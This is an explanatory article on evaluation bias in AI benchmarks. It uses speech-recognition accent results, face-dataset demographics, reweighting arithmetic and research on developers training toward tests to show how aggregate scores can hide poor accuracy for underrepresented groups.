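# Evaluation bias: how unrepresentative benchmarks make AI models look accurate for everyone

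## What evaluation bias is

Evaluation bias is the error of judging an AI model with test data or scoring rules that do not reflect the people and cases the model handles in use. Developers usually judge models with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test cases with a scoring rule for comparing models. When a group of people is rare or absent in the test cases, a model can work badly for that group and still score very well. Buyers, users and regulators may then take the score as proof that the model works for everyone.

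A well-measured example comes from speech recognition, where developers have long tested software on LibriSpeech, a collection of recordings of people reading books aloud. The score is the word error rate, which is the number of words the software gets wrong, leaves out or adds, divided by the number of words in the correct transcript. In *Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?*, Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and colleagues (2026) ran nine recognisers on the main LibriSpeech test and on Common Voice, a set of volunteers' recordings that come with the speakers' own descriptions of their accents. Three of the nine were versions of OpenAI's Whisper.

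| Word error rate (%) | LibriSpeech | Common Voice, all speakers | Canadian accent | Indian accent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper-small | 3.5 | 16.6 | 6.3 | 17.6 |
| Whisper-medium | 3.0 | 12.6 | 4.2 | 13.2 |
| Whisper-large-v3 | 1.9 | 11.0 | 3.6 | 19.0 |

A company that chose by LibriSpeech scores would pick Whisper-large-v3, but that version is the least accurate of the three for callers with Indian accents. The Common Voice average would lead to the same choice. On the 511 Indian-accented recordings, Whisper-large-v3 had an error rate of 19.0%, compared with 17.6% for the next-worst version and 13.2% for Whisper-medium. With so few recordings, the gap between 19.0% and 17.6% may be partly chance, but the gap with Whisper-medium is harder to explain that way. About half of Whisper-large-v3's errors were words that nobody had spoken. For example, it transcribed one sentence about a man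 named Boyd as "the 1st day of" repeated over and over. Comparisons between versions are more reliable than comparisons between accents, because all three versions transcribed the same recordings, while the speakers read different sentences into their own microphones.

LibriSpeech could not have exposed this problem. It has no labels for speakers' accents, and its builders chose the speakers for the main test by how well an older recogniser transcribed them. According to the dataset's page on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and data, they ran the recogniser over all the recordings and ranked the speakers by its error rate. The half with fewer errors became the "clean" part, from which the main test comes, because the builders wanted better sound and accents closer to US English. A second, harder test draws on the third quarter of the ranking, according to *Quantizing Whisper-small*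 (2025), so the speakers with whom the older recogniser did worst are apparently in neither test. The problem came to light only through cross-benchmark testing, which means testing a model on further benchmarks drawn from other sources or populations.

### From training data to release

In *A Framework for Understanding Sources of Harm*, Suresh and Guttag (2021) identify seven points in a model's life cycle where harm can enter. Their running example is a model that helps a lender decide on loans. The lender first chooses a target population, such as everyone who has applied for a loan before, and collects records on some of them. Out of 1,000 records, the lender might use 600 to train the model, 100 to choose between versions of it and 300 to test the final one. The lender then scores the test with a metric, a rule that turns the model's answers into a number. The most familiar metric is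 the share of correct answers. An average over all 300 cases, regardless of group, is called an aggregate score.

Those 300 records come from the same 1,000 as the training data, so anyone missing from the 1,000 is also missing from the test. A benchmark usually comes from outside the lender, so it could reveal the gap, but only if its makers included the people the lender left out.

Once the lender releases the model, it handles its use population, the people or cases it is actually applied to. Suresh and Guttag warn that this population may not resemble the one the data came from. The use population may also differ from the customers, though the two are easy to confuse. A radiologist uses X-ray software, for example, but the use population is the patients in the images. In *Representation in AI Evaluations*, Bergman, Hendricks and colleagues (2023) argue that evaluators should think first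 of the people in the data.

Developers rerun the standard benchmarks at each release, even when their main aim is something else, such as adding languages, to check that the new model has not become much worse. In *Connecting the Dots*, Metzger, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) found 61 evaluations on English benchmarks in the technical reports for prominent speech recognisers released between 2021 and 2025. Only twelve took some account of accent diversity, while mainstream US English was always included. Developers will therefore know before release if a new recogniser does worse on US English, but they may well not know if it does worse on Vietnamese English.

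### Data, metrics and the single scale

According to Suresh and Guttag, evaluation bias occurs when the benchmark data for a task do not represent the population the model is used on. They add that a poor choice of metric makes the bias worse, and that it ultimately comes from the wish to compare all models on one scale.

First, a benchmark can leave out some of the people who will use a model. Whisper's large version has a reported error rate of 3% on LibriSpeech. Dahal and Dahal (2026), in *A Nepali-Accented English Evaluation Dataset for Automatic Speech Recognition*, measured 38% on English spoken by 57 people from Nepal. They caution that this is not a controlled measure of the effect of accent, because they took the LibriSpeech figure from the model's documentation rather than rerunning the test under the same conditions. Still, a user in Kathmandu would learn very little from the 3%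 figure about how well Whisper would transcribe their English.

Metrics can hide differences between groups even when the test data include everyone, because a single overall figure does not separate one group's errors from another's. In *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025) studied CheXzero, a model that detects disease in chest X-rays. On a test set of 666 cases, it matched or outperformed board-certified radiologists at detecting three conditions, by a standard measure of how well a model separates patients with a condition from those without it. The researchers also measured how often the model labelled ill patients as healthy in each group. In a collection of 357,167 images from Boston, nearly half of them of women, the model made this error more often for women, patients aged 18 to 40 and Black patients,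 and more often still for Black women.

Reporting a model's score separately for each group, as Yang and colleagues did, is called disaggregated evaluation. *Designing Disaggregated Evaluations of AI Systems* (2021) stresses that the evaluator's design choices influence the results and the conclusions people draw from them. The choice of which type of error to measure matters as much as the choice of groups. Suresh and Guttag observe that with a model that predicts crime, the police may care most about not missing a dangerous person, while residents care about not being wrongly flagged.

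As for the single scale, its attraction is obvious: one number per model makes it easy to say which model is better. But developers then build towards that number. A gap in one company's training data harms that company's model, whereas a gap in a popular benchmark misleads everyone who competes on it. Suresh and Guttag's notation, slightly simplified, shows where the trouble sits:

E = k(f, X, Y)

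Here f is the model, X the test inputs, Y the answers that count as correct, k the metric and E the resulting score. The formula has no term for the use population, so that population affects E only if somebody chose X, Y and k with it in mind.

### Causing a failure and failing to reveal it

Representation bias occurs when the data used to build a model underrepresents some groups, so the model works less well for them. Evaluation bias hides this failure rather than causing it.

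Suresh and Guttag imagine two colleagues at a hospital. One trains a model on patient records to detect heart attacks and finds that it misses more of them in women than in men. She suspects that the records include too few women who had heart attacks, so she collects more of their records and retrains the model, which improves. The other builds a model to choose laboratory technicians from their résumés, using ratings that people gave earlier candidates. It rarely recommends women. He adds many more women to the data, but nothing changes, because the ratings were a poor measure of ability and the new résumés came with the same kind of rating.

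The heart-attack researcher found the problem because she checked the model's results for women separately. If she had checked only its overall accuracy on a test set with few women, she would probably have released it, even though the training data would have been just as limited.

Adding people to a benchmark does not help when the answer key is wrong about them. In the hiring case, a new test could include as many women as men but still use the old human ratings as the correct answers. The model would score well on the women too, because it reproduces those ratings faithfully.

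Bergman and colleagues consider poor evaluation data perhaps a greater challenge than poor training data, and difficult to detect. If the training data has a shortage, a good test will produce a bad score, which makes people look for the cause. A shortage in the test data is harder to notice because it can produce a good score, which people rarely investigate.

### Representative of whom?

A representative test set, where groups appear in the same proportions as in the use population, is only a partial remedy. It gives a fair estimate of how often the model will be right overall, but may give almost no information about its accuracy for small groups. Suresh and Guttag mention a medical dataset of adults aged 18 to 40 in which 5% are pregnant. A representative test set of 300 such people would include 15 who are pregnant, and a single mistake among them would change the model's measured accuracy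 for that group by almost seven percentage points.

A balanced test set has about the same number of cases from each group, regardless of each group's share of the population. With 150 pregnant people and 150 others, the two scores become comparable, but the plain average describes a population in which half of all adults are pregnant. Evaluators can correct this by reweighting the average so that each group counts by its share of a chosen population. However, reweighting can't add kinds of cases that are missing from the test. As Bergman and colleagues put it, giving a few cases more weight amounts to copying them, which adds no variety.

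Which kind is better depends on the question, and both need a named population. Bergman and colleagues give the example of a model that detects hate speech in Portuguese anywhere in the world. A random sample of Portuguese from the web would consist mostly of Brazilian text. It might represent online Portuguese accurately but be useless for testing how well the model works in Mozambique. Equal numbers from each country would be fairer, but if the Mozambican examples were repetitive or bland, the test would still miss much of the abuse there. Some words also change meaning between countries, such as "bicha", which means a queue in Portugal and is a slur in Brazil.

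The same question arises on a small scale with Dahal and Dahal's test set. They made it for speakers whom other benchmarks overlook, but 79% of their participants are aged 18 to 30 and more than half work in engineering or technology. The test set may therefore represent young Nepali engineers better than Nepali speakers of English in general. They list this skew among its limitations.

Dataset makers do not often consider which groups of people their data represents. Bergman and colleagues reviewed 32 papers from the 2022 datasets and benchmarks track of NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. A quarter of the papers claimed that their data was diverse, and an eighth claimed that it was representative. Only three reported explicitly considering groups of people when putting the data together.

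### Two meanings of "objective"

A benchmark score can be called objective because every model took the same test under the same rules, so nobody's preference for a company affects the result. It can also be called objective because it holds equally for every group of people. Whisper-large-v3's 1.9% on LibriSpeech is objective in the first sense, since anyone can run the model on the same recordings and recount the errors, but it falls far short of the second.

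The first kind of objectivity is useful. Raji, Bender and colleagues (2021), in *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*, trace it to the 1980s, when IBM and DARPA, the US military's research agency, promoted shared data and common scoring for speech recognition and machine translation. Critics had accused the field of preferring glamorous theory to working systems, and a fixed test made progress visible. Informed comparison of face recognition systems was also impossible until the US government's FERET programme, which began in 1993, because few developers had reported results on a common set of images.

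A benchmark score can become misleading when people repeat it without saying what was tested. A technical report gives the score along with the name of the test. A leaderboard keeps the score and the rank, and an advertisement may keep only "most accurate". Every statement along the way can be true, yet a reader of the advertisement has every reason to think the claim covers people like them. *The Benchmark Trap* (Branford and Kraft, 2026) describes how a limited technical result becomes public evidence of a model's quality in this way. Developers, buyers, regulators and journalists all rely on benchmarks, for different purposes. Branford and Kraft point out that the European Union's AI Act calls for benchmarking the accuracy of high-risk systems, so gaps in a test can affect which products reach the market.

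Raji and colleagues argue that a benchmark cannot measure general ability, because every dataset is finite and was assembled at a particular time from what was available. They compare such benchmarks to a museum in a Sesame Street book that promises to show everything in the whole wide world, but whose last door, marked "Everything Else", leads outside. Their main examples are ImageNet, a large collection of labelled pictures, and GLUE, a set of language tasks. GLUE's creators asked colleagues informally for ideas, received 30 proposals and kept a handful, partly on practical grounds such as licensing. In January 2021 Microsoft announced that one of its models had surpassed human performance on GLUE's successor, SuperGLUE, which had eight tasks, all in English. Microsoft called this an important milestone toward general AI.

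GLUE's creators reasonably argued that a person who knows a language can use it for any task, so a model that does well on varied tasks has shown something that a narrow test would miss. Raji and colleagues accept that such a model can carry its skill across the included tasks, but deny that this amounts to understanding language in general. Evaluation bias raises a simpler objection, which is that a benchmark can cover many tasks without representing many kinds of people. For example, eight tasks in one variety of English still test only that variety.

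Calling a benchmark general also gives its makers an excuse not to report whom the data leave out. Raji and colleagues warn that aggregate scores on supposedly general benchmarks could hide poor performance on minority groups and so help to justify releasing a model. Their evidence came mainly from audits of commercial face-analysis products. *Gender Shades* is the best known of these audits. Their complaint about loose claims still largely applies. Branford and Kraft cite a 2025 review of 445 language-model benchmarks, more than half of which used a contested definition of the ability they were supposed to measure, or did not define it at all.

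Raji and colleagues want benchmarks for concrete tasks with a stated scope. They do not think bigger benchmarks would solve the problem, because a larger benchmark's claim to cover everything would still be false. Suresh and Guttag recommend new and more representative benchmarks. The two positions are compatible if each benchmark comes with a description of the people in it. For the main LibriSpeech test, that description would be people reading books aloud whose speech an older recogniser transcribed comparatively well.

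## How one score can hide a failing group

An aggregate score is a weighted average, and the weights are the groups' shares of the test cases. Write p₁, p₂ and so on for those shares, and e₁, e₂ and so on for the model's error rate within each group. The overall error rate is

E = p₁e₁ + p₂e₂ + …

No group's error rate can exceed 1, so a group with share p of the test can add at most p to the total error rate. If a group makes up 4.4% of the test, a model that gets all of that group's cases wrong loses only 4.4 percentage points of accuracy. *Designing Disaggregated Evaluations of AI Systems* gives an example with 100 cases, 90 from one group and 10 from another. A model that is always right about the first group and always wrong about the second is 90% accurate.

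The cap applies to metrics that count each case as right or wrong. Word error rate has no cap, because a recogniser can add more words than the speaker said, but a small group's error rate is still weighted by its share of the words.

A model can have a low average error but a high error for some small group, which Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues call "representation disparity" in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization* (2018).

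### Two models that swap places

Suppose model A errs on 1% of cases from the majority and 35% of cases from a minority, while model B errs on 3% of both. If the minority's share of the test is p, the two scores are

E(A) = 0.01(1 − p) + 0.35p = 0.01 + 0.34p

E(B) = 0.03(1 − p) + 0.03p = 0.03

B's score is the same whatever the mix, but A's depends heavily on who is in the test.

| Minority share of the test | Model A's error | Model B's error | Winner |
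|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0% | 3.0% | A |
| 4.4% | 2.5% | 3.0% | A |
| 5.9% | 3.0% | 3.0% | tie |
| 25% | 9.5% | 3.0% | B |
| 50% | 18.0% | 3.0% | B |

The 4.4% is a real figure from *Gender Shades*, which reported it as the share of darker-skinned women in one benchmark of face images. With that share, A wins by half a point. If a quarter of a company's customers were in the minority group, the company would expect a 2.5% error rate from A based on the benchmark, but would get 9.5%.

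To find where the order flips, set the two scores equal: 0.01 + 0.34p = 0.03, so p = 0.02/0.34, or about 5.9%. More generally, if A is better than B by g points for the majority and worse by l points for the minority, the order flips at

p = g / (g + l)

Here g is 2 and l is 32, which gives 2/34. The same calculation also gives the highest error rate A could have on minority cases without losing its lead, which is 46% when the minority makes up 4.4% of the test.

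Real models do change rank when a test's mix of questions changes. *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025) sorts the questions of existing language-model benchmarks by subject and compares 15 models on them. On science questions, 29.5% of the pairs of models ranked in the opposite order from their order on art and sports questions. Similar overall scores also hid different strengths. Among pairs with overall accuracies no more than 5 points apart, the median gap was 1.24 points overall, but 4.70 points when the gaps in each subject were averaged. These categories are topics rather than groups of people, but an overall score averages across both in the same way.

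The mix can also distort comparisons between languages. According to *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic*, MMLU, a widely used English exam benchmark, leans towards the humanities and social sciences, while 76.1% of the questions in its Korean counterpart are on science, technology, engineering and mathematics. A model's lower score on the Korean benchmark could therefore come from weakness in Korean or in those subjects.

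### Why a representative test set is not enough

Even a test that represents a model's users in the right proportions can favour a model that often fails the minority. Suppose that 4.4% of users belong to the minority, the same share as in the test. In every 1,000 uses, A makes about 25 mistakes and B makes 30, so A is more accurate overall. Compared with B, A makes about 19 fewer mistakes for the majority but 14 more for the minority, for whom it is wrong about one time in three. Deciding whether that trade is acceptable requires a judgement about fairness as well as a comparison of average accuracy.

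Training has a similar problem. In an early version of their framework, *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning*, Suresh and Guttag (2019) note that a model will probably serve a group less well if it makes up only 5% of the population, even when the training data mirror the population perfectly.

Disaggregated evaluation would expose A, but its precision depends on the number of minority cases. In a representative test of 1,000 cases, a 4.4% group has 44. The usual 95% margin of error for an observed error rate e on n cases is

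margin ≈ 1.96 × √( e(1 − e) / n )

With 44 minority cases and an observed error rate of about 10% (four or five mistakes), the margin of error is about 9 points, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1% to 19%. For the 956 majority cases, the same observed rate would have a margin of 1.9 points. Because the margin shrinks with the square root of the number of cases, halving it takes four times as many cases. To get the minority's margin down to 2 points, the evaluator would need about 865 minority cases. A representative test set would need nearly 20,000 cases in total to include that many, while a balanced one would need fewer than 2,000.

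*Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) warns that the formula for this margin is unreliable below a few hundred cases, because it assumes a bell-shaped spread of results that small samples do not have. For example, if a model makes no mistakes on 44 cases, the formula gives a margin of zero, yet a model with a true error rate of 5% would also make none about one time in ten. For an observed error rate of 10%, the Wilson interval, a standard alternative, runs from about 4% to 22%, which is as wide as the formula's range but higher.

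Forty-four cases are still enough to catch a failure as large as A's. The evaluator would expect about 15 mistakes from A and one or two from B, a difference that chance would very rarely produce. But the sample is too small to distinguish a 6% error rate on the minority group from a 12% one, since the expected counts are about three and five mistakes.

The shortage gets much worse when evaluators combine characteristics. In *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups*, Herlihy, Truong and colleagues (2024) used a test set of 5,000 diabetes patients, including 2,689 women. Of these women, 620 were over 80, and only six of those were Hispanic. Dividing the patients by gender, age and ethnicity produced 32 groups, eight of which had fewer than ten patients. Herlihy and colleagues observe that evaluators usually leave such groups out or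 merge them into "other", so nobody checks whether the model fails for them.

Evaluators can instead use data from related groups. Herlihy and colleagues estimate the score for older Hispanic women partly from the scores of other older patients, other Hispanic patients and other women, then adjust the estimate for that specific combination to the extent the data support it. On two public datasets and several partly simulated ones, their estimates were much more accurate than scoring each group separately, especially for the smallest groups.

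Borrowing data from related groups involves a trade-off, which *SureMap* (2024) explains by comparing two simple methods. One gives each group its own average, which is right in the long run but very noisy for small groups. The other gives every group the overall average, which is stable but wrong wherever groups differ. Borrowing falls between the two, so it works best when a small group resembles the groups it borrows from. If a model fails patients with one combination of characteristics in a way that it fails no related group, data from six such patients will hardly shift the estimate.

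### Reweighting and its limits

When a test has the wrong mix of groups, reweighting replaces their shares of the test with their shares of the use population, written q₁, q₂ and so on:

E(reweighted) = q₁e₁ + q₂e₂ + …

This is the same as giving every test case from a group the weight q/p, the group's share in use divided by its share in the test. If the minority makes up 4.4% of the test and 25% of cases in use, each minority case counts 5.7 times and each majority case 0.78 times. Model A's error becomes 9.5% and B's remains 3%, so the ranking reverses even though the test cases are the same.

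Reweighting makes the score less precise. In a test of 1,000 cases, A's plain score of 2.5% has a margin of error of about 0.9 points. The reweighted score of 9.5% has a margin of about 3.6 points, because just 44 cases now account for a quarter of the score. *Robust importance-weighted cross-validation under sample selection bias* (2017) derives the general result that a reweighted score is less certain the more often large weights occur.

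Reweighting cannot make up for a group with no test cases, because its share of the test, p, is zero, which leaves the weight q/p undefined. *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* (2019) gives the underlying condition that every kind of case occurring in use must have some chance of appearing in the test data. Otherwise, even unlimited test data may not be enough to determine the error rate in use, unless the evaluator makes further assumptions.

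Suppose the test contains only majority cases, and the minority is 25% of the use population. Model A errs on 1% of majority cases, which adds 0.75 percentage points to its overall error in use. Its errors on the minority, which the test doesn't measure, could add anywhere from 0 to 25 points, so its overall error lies between 0.75% and 25.75%. Model B errs on 3% of majority cases, so its overall error lies between 2.25% and 27.25%. The two ranges overlap almost entirely, so the evaluator cannot tell from the test which model is better in use.

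Lenders routinely face this problem. Hand (2006) explains in *Classifier Technology and the Illusion of Progress* that a bank only learns whether applicants repay if it lends to them. Its records therefore contain no outcomes for the people it turned down, although any new scoring rule must score every applicant.

Reweighting also assumes that the cases within each group are the same kind in the test as in use. Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*, show how reweighting can fail when this is not true. Without looking at the outcomes, they estimated the accuracy, on a scale from 0 to 1, of a model that predicts which customers of a music streaming service will cancel. When they added less active customers, the reweighted estimate was off by only 0.01, compared with 0.12 for an estimate that assumed nothing had changed. They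 then simulated a data fault that recorded zero activity for a random half of the customers. Reweighting treated these customers as if they had really stopped listening, and its estimate was off by 0.16, compared with 0.09 for assuming no change.

The same could happen with groups of people. If the only minority speakers in a test recorded themselves reading aloud in a quiet room, giving their results more weight will not show how well a speech recogniser handles their phone calls.

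### Choosing many times by one score

Developers try many versions of a model and keep the changes that improve its score. When the minority makes up 4.4% of the test, cutting the majority's error by one point raises the score by 0.956 points, about 22 times the 0.044 points gained by cutting the minority's error by the same amount. A developer could therefore keep a change that cut the majority's error by one point and raised the minority's by 20, because the score would still go up.

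Training adds to the problem, because developers usually train models to minimise average error. Hashimoto and colleagues add that the imbalance can grow, because people who get poor results are more likely to stop using a product. They then supply less data for the next version, which serves them worse. In one of their simulations, two groups of equal size started with similarly high accuracy. Chance differences made one group shrink slightly, the retrained model favoured the other, and after 500 rounds the first group had almost disappeared.

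If a company draws its test cases from current users, a group that stops using the product also disappears from the test. Suppose poor service drives the minority in the earlier example from 25% of users to below 5.9%. Model A, which fails that minority, would then overtake B even on a test that perfectly represented current users.

Repeatedly choosing the model with the best score also favors lucky models. Suppose 100 models all have a true error rate of 3% and make mistakes independently. On a test of 1,000 cases, the luckiest would probably have an error rate below 2%. Hand argued that some methods will likewise do well by chance on the standard collections of datasets that researchers used to compare methods, and that the problem grows as more people use a collection. The field can thus overfit to the whole collection, which means that researchers adapt their methods to its peculiarities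 rather than to the problems it was supposed to represent.

Hand argued more broadly that much of the reported progress in classification, the task of sorting cases into categories, was an illusion. He took ten datasets at random and compared the best published result on each with linear discriminant analysis, a simple method from 1936. The old method achieved at least 85% of the possible improvement over always guessing the most common category. Newer methods could add only the small remainder, and such small gains can easily vanish when the cases in use differ from those in the test. Model A's two-point lead among the majority is a gain of this kind.

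He illustrated the point with records from a large British bank. Using data on 2,500 loan customers, he built a simple linear rule and a more complex decision tree to predict who would default, then applied both to later customers. The tree was better at first, but its advantage faded around the 40,000th customer as the bank's clientele changed. The loans ran for two years, so the bank could not have known the outcomes it needed to build the tree until about the time the tree lost its advantage.

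Friedman (2006) replied in *Comment* that people may oversell new methods that are still important progress. In *Rejoinder*, Hand agreed that there had been substantial advances but doubted that they were as large in real problems as researchers often claimed. Neural networks have since made gains too large to dismiss as an illusion. Hand's argument is stronger for small differences between good models, which most leaderboards now display.

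His worry about overfitting also has less support than one might expect. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan point out in *Datasets*, a chapter of their textbook on fairness and machine learning, that researchers evaluate models on popular test sets tens of thousands of times. Yet when a team rebuilt two image benchmarks from scratch, the models that had done better on the old tests generally did better on the new ones too. This may be because researchers tend to publish only clear improvements, which limits how much they can learn about a test from small changes in the score.

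That is good evidence that developers had not merely fitted their models to particular pictures. It is much weaker evidence about how the models perform on people the benchmark leaves out, because the team deliberately collected the new images the same way as the old ones, so anyone missing from the first version would probably be missing from the second.

### Developers who train towards the test

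Selection can neglect a group unintentionally, but developers also have a reason to concentrate on what they know a test covers. *Strategic Evaluation* (Truong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) analyses this as a game between an evaluator and a developer. The evaluator wants models to do well on average across all the tasks people need, with each task weighted by how often people encounter it. This is the same average as before, with tasks in place of groups. But the evaluator knows about only some of the tasks. It announces how it will choose test tasks and score models, the developer picks a model, and the evaluator then publishes the score. The developer cares only about that score.

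Truong and colleagues prove that if the evaluator announces a fixed set of tasks that leaves something out, no scoring rule can guarantee the best model for society. The proof starts with any model that scores below the maximum on the announced tasks. If this model excels at an untested task that matters enough to outweigh all the others, society would be better off with it, but the developer has no reason to build it. The proof shows that this is always possible, not that it happens with every benchmark.

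Models A and B fit the pattern. If the announced task is recognising the majority's speech, A has an error rate of 1% and B has an error rate of 3%, so the developer releases A. But B would better serve any population with more than 5.9% minority speakers. Nobody has cheated or seen the test questions in advance, and A is better at the task that the evaluator measured.

The proposed remedy is to keep the tasks secret and draw one at random. The developer's best plan is then to do well on average across everything that might come up, including tasks that the evaluator does not actually have. A developer who suspects that the test may include Nepali-accented English has a reason to train for it, even if no such test exists. Truong and colleagues show that the loss to society, compared with the best possible model, is at most

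4 × B × TV

where B is the largest difference that the choice of model can make on any task, and TV is the distance between what the developer expects in the test and what people need. If the two match exactly, the loss is zero. If the developer has never thought of a group either, secrecy does nothing for that group.

A score based on one random task is very noisy, so an evaluator would want to use more. But developers learn something from each published result about what the evaluator tends to test. If the evaluator reveals k tasks in each of t rounds, out of N possible tasks, the limit on the loss grows in proportion to kt/(kt + N). With 400 possible tasks and 20 revealed each round, that fraction reaches one half after 20 rounds. The evaluator can counter this by using complaints and audits to find what is missing from the test and adding it.

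Truong and colleagues simulated this using the results of 48 AI systems on MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU. They described the questions in terms of eight underlying skills and told the evaluator about only four. The loss kept growing over 200 rounds without corrections, but peaked and then fell when corrections were made. The worst combination was revealing many tasks and correcting slowly, which they say is how many benchmarks operate by default.

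The model defines coverage in terms of tasks rather than groups of people. Having too many tasks in English is one example of poor coverage. The model also depends on developers' beliefs, which are hard to measure, and secret tests are harder for outsiders to check. Corrections are also slow in practice. Truong and colleagues note that HELM, a large public suite of language-model tests, added only about 20 benchmarks in five years.

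Making a test private doesn't correct how it weights different abilities, so a private test may also reward the wrong ones. In *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem*, Dave, Truong and colleagues (2026) simulated a market in which language models played some of the participants. Moving from public to private tests narrowed the gap between scores and user satisfaction on most benchmarks but widened it on a few, depending on which abilities the private tests weighted more heavily.

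Developers have an incentive to train models for the test. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) observes that any task precise enough to serve as a benchmark is also precise enough to train for. It gives the example of a model that always guesses, which scores higher on multiple-choice medical questions but is less helpful to doctors. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (2026) adds that special training on relatively few tasks can change the rank of models near the top of a leaderboard.

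### When a narrow benchmark still picks the right model

A narrow benchmark still ranks models correctly if error rates for different groups fall together. Suppose model C errs on 1% of majority cases and 7% of minority cases, while model D errs on 3% and 17%. C is better for both groups, so it would score higher whatever their shares of the benchmark, even if there were no minority cases.

The score would still be misleading, because the benchmark would show an error rate of 1% for C when the rate for the minority is seven times as high. This matters less to a company that must choose between C and D than to a hospital deciding whether either is safe to use.

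Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan defend benchmarks mainly by arguing that the order of models often carries over to new data, though they accept that a model's absolute score is of little use beyond the particular dataset. They also admit that very different cases amount to a different task, for which the old ranking is no guide. Researchers do not understand well what happens in the wide range of cases between that extreme and a fresh sample of the same data. The order has sometimes failed to carry over. Of the three Whisper versions described earlier, the best on LibriSpeech was the worst on Indian-accented recordings.

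Even when a benchmark's overall ranking is stable, the order of models with similar scores may not be. *Are Near-Tied LLM Rankings Robust to Family-DIF-Guided Benchmark Recomposition?* (2026) examines five language-model benchmarks by rescoring models only on questions that show little sign of favouring one family of models over another. In four of the five, overall rankings stayed stable, but models within about a point of each other swapped places more often than they did on comparable random selections of questions. The study concerns families of models, not groups of people, but buyers often choose between a few leading models with similar scores, and A led B by only half a point.

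Whether groups' accuracies rise together is an empirical question, because the algebra allows for both pairs like A and B and pairs like C and D. A benchmark that leaves a group out cannot show which kind is more common. To find out, researchers have to test many models on the same groups and check whether the models that are more accurate for the majority are also more accurate for everyone else.

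## Who is represented in widely used benchmarks

The makers of a benchmark rarely publish a full account of who is in it, so other researchers have had to count. They must assign each person, picture or question to a group, and every way of doing that introduces its own errors.

### Faces

For years the standard test of face recognition was Labeled Faces in the Wild (LFW), a set of 13,233 web photographs of 5,749 people, mostly celebrities, released by University of Massachusetts researchers in 2007. The software has to decide whether two photographs show the same person. *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) cites a 2014 estimate that LFW is 77.5% male and 83.5% white. It also notes that one system had reached 97.35% accuracy on LFW, with no breakdown by race or gender. If 22.5% of the comparisons involved women and all the system's mistakes were about women, it could have had that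 same score while being wrong about women nearly 12% of the time.

*Labeled Faces in the Wild*, the dataset's home page, acknowledges that LFW has very few children, no babies, few people over 80 and relatively few women, and that many ethnicities barely appear. It adds that the dataset is too small for strong conclusions about subgroups and was published to help researchers rather than to vet commercial products. Companies still used it, and the page's change log for 2014 and 2015 records results from commercial systems, including those of Baidu and Face++.

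The way LFW's makers gathered its pictures may explain some of the skew. They kept only faces that an older program, the Viola-Jones face detector, had found, so LFW lacks people whose faces the program tended to miss. LibriSpeech's main test lacks some speakers for a similar reason. The makers of IJB-A, a benchmark that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) released in 2015, tried to avoid this problem by choosing images without a detector, and they also aimed for geographic diversity.

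Buolamwini and Gebru counted the people with lighter and darker skin in IJB-A and in Adience, a 2014 benchmark for guessing age and gender from photographs. One of them assigned each person, based on a single picture, one of the six types on the Fitzpatrick scale, which dermatologists use to classify skin. They called types I to III lighter and IV to VI darker. They also built a more balanced dataset, the Pilot Parliaments Benchmark, from official portraits of members of parliament in three African and three European countries.

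| Share of people (%) | IJB-A | Adience | Pilot Parliaments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darker-skinned women | 4.4 | 7.4 | 21.3 |
| Darker-skinned men | 16.0 | 6.4 | 25.0 |
| Lighter-skinned women | 20.2 | 44.6 | 23.3 |
| Lighter-skinned men | 59.4 | 41.6 | 30.3 |
| People counted | 500 | 2,194 | 1,270 |

IJB-A has a larger share of darker-skinned people than Adience, but most of those people are men. Only 22 of its 500 people are darker-skinned women. Adience has slightly more women than men, so checking only its gender balance would not have revealed a problem.

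These percentages depend heavily on which skin types count as dark. In *Gender Classification and Bias Mitigation in Facial Images*, Wu, Protopapas and colleagues (2020) relabelled Adience and counted only types V and VI as dark. By their count, dark-skinned women made up 2.5% of the dataset rather than 7.4%. In each study, one author labelled the images, though Wu and colleagues had a second person check the labels. The scale is also coarse for most of the world's population, since three of its six types can apply to people whom others would call white. Lighting and camera settings can change how dark someone looks in a photograph.

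Buolamwini and Gebru rejected race labels because racial categories differ between countries and change over time, and because skin colour varies widely within each category. Gender labels also involve guesswork. For their benchmark, they inferred gender from names, titles such as "Ms" and appearance. Another team labelled LFW by combining existing labels with an online service that guesses gender from first names, then checked the pictures by eye three times. Such labels record how a person seems to others, which may not be how the person identifies.

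These counts are dated, and researchers have since built more balanced test sets. FairFace has 108,000 pictures balanced across seven racial groups. The Pilot Parliaments set is also more balanced, but its portraits have steady lighting and little variation in pose, so it is probably an easier test than ordinary snapshots. For assessing face recognition products, LFW's makers point to NIST's tests of vendors' software.

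### Where ImageNet's pictures come from

Developers usually use "ImageNet" to mean the 1.2 million pictures in 1,000 categories from a 2012 competition. Only three of those categories describe people (groom, baseball player and scuba diver), while 118 are breeds of dog, according to the textbook chapter *Datasets*. But the pictures in the other categories can still represent some countries better than others, because kitchens, shops and wedding clothes look different from one country to another.

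In *No Classification without Representation* (2017), Shankar, Halpern and colleagues used web addresses and surrounding text to work out which countries the pictures in two datasets came from. The datasets were ImageNet's larger 2011 release, with 14 million images, and Open Images, a 2016 collection of about 9 million.

| Share of traceable pictures (%) | ImageNet | Open Images |
|---|---|---|
| United States | about 45 | over 32 |
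| China | 1 | 1 |
| India | 2.1 | 2 |

Shankar and colleagues could work out the location of only about 2 million of the pictures in Open Images, and a smaller proportion of those in ImageNet. If Indian websites contained fewer clues to their location than American ones, India's true share would be higher than estimated. They thought such errors were unlikely to change the broad pattern, which seems right given the size of the gaps.

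Place of origin is an imprecise guide to what people look like. In Buolamwini and Gebru's dataset of parliamentarians, about a fifth of the South African members have lighter skin. Buolamwini and Gebru also criticise a NIST report on gender classification, which used country of origin as a stand-in for ethnicity, for including no African or Caribbean countries among its ten locations.

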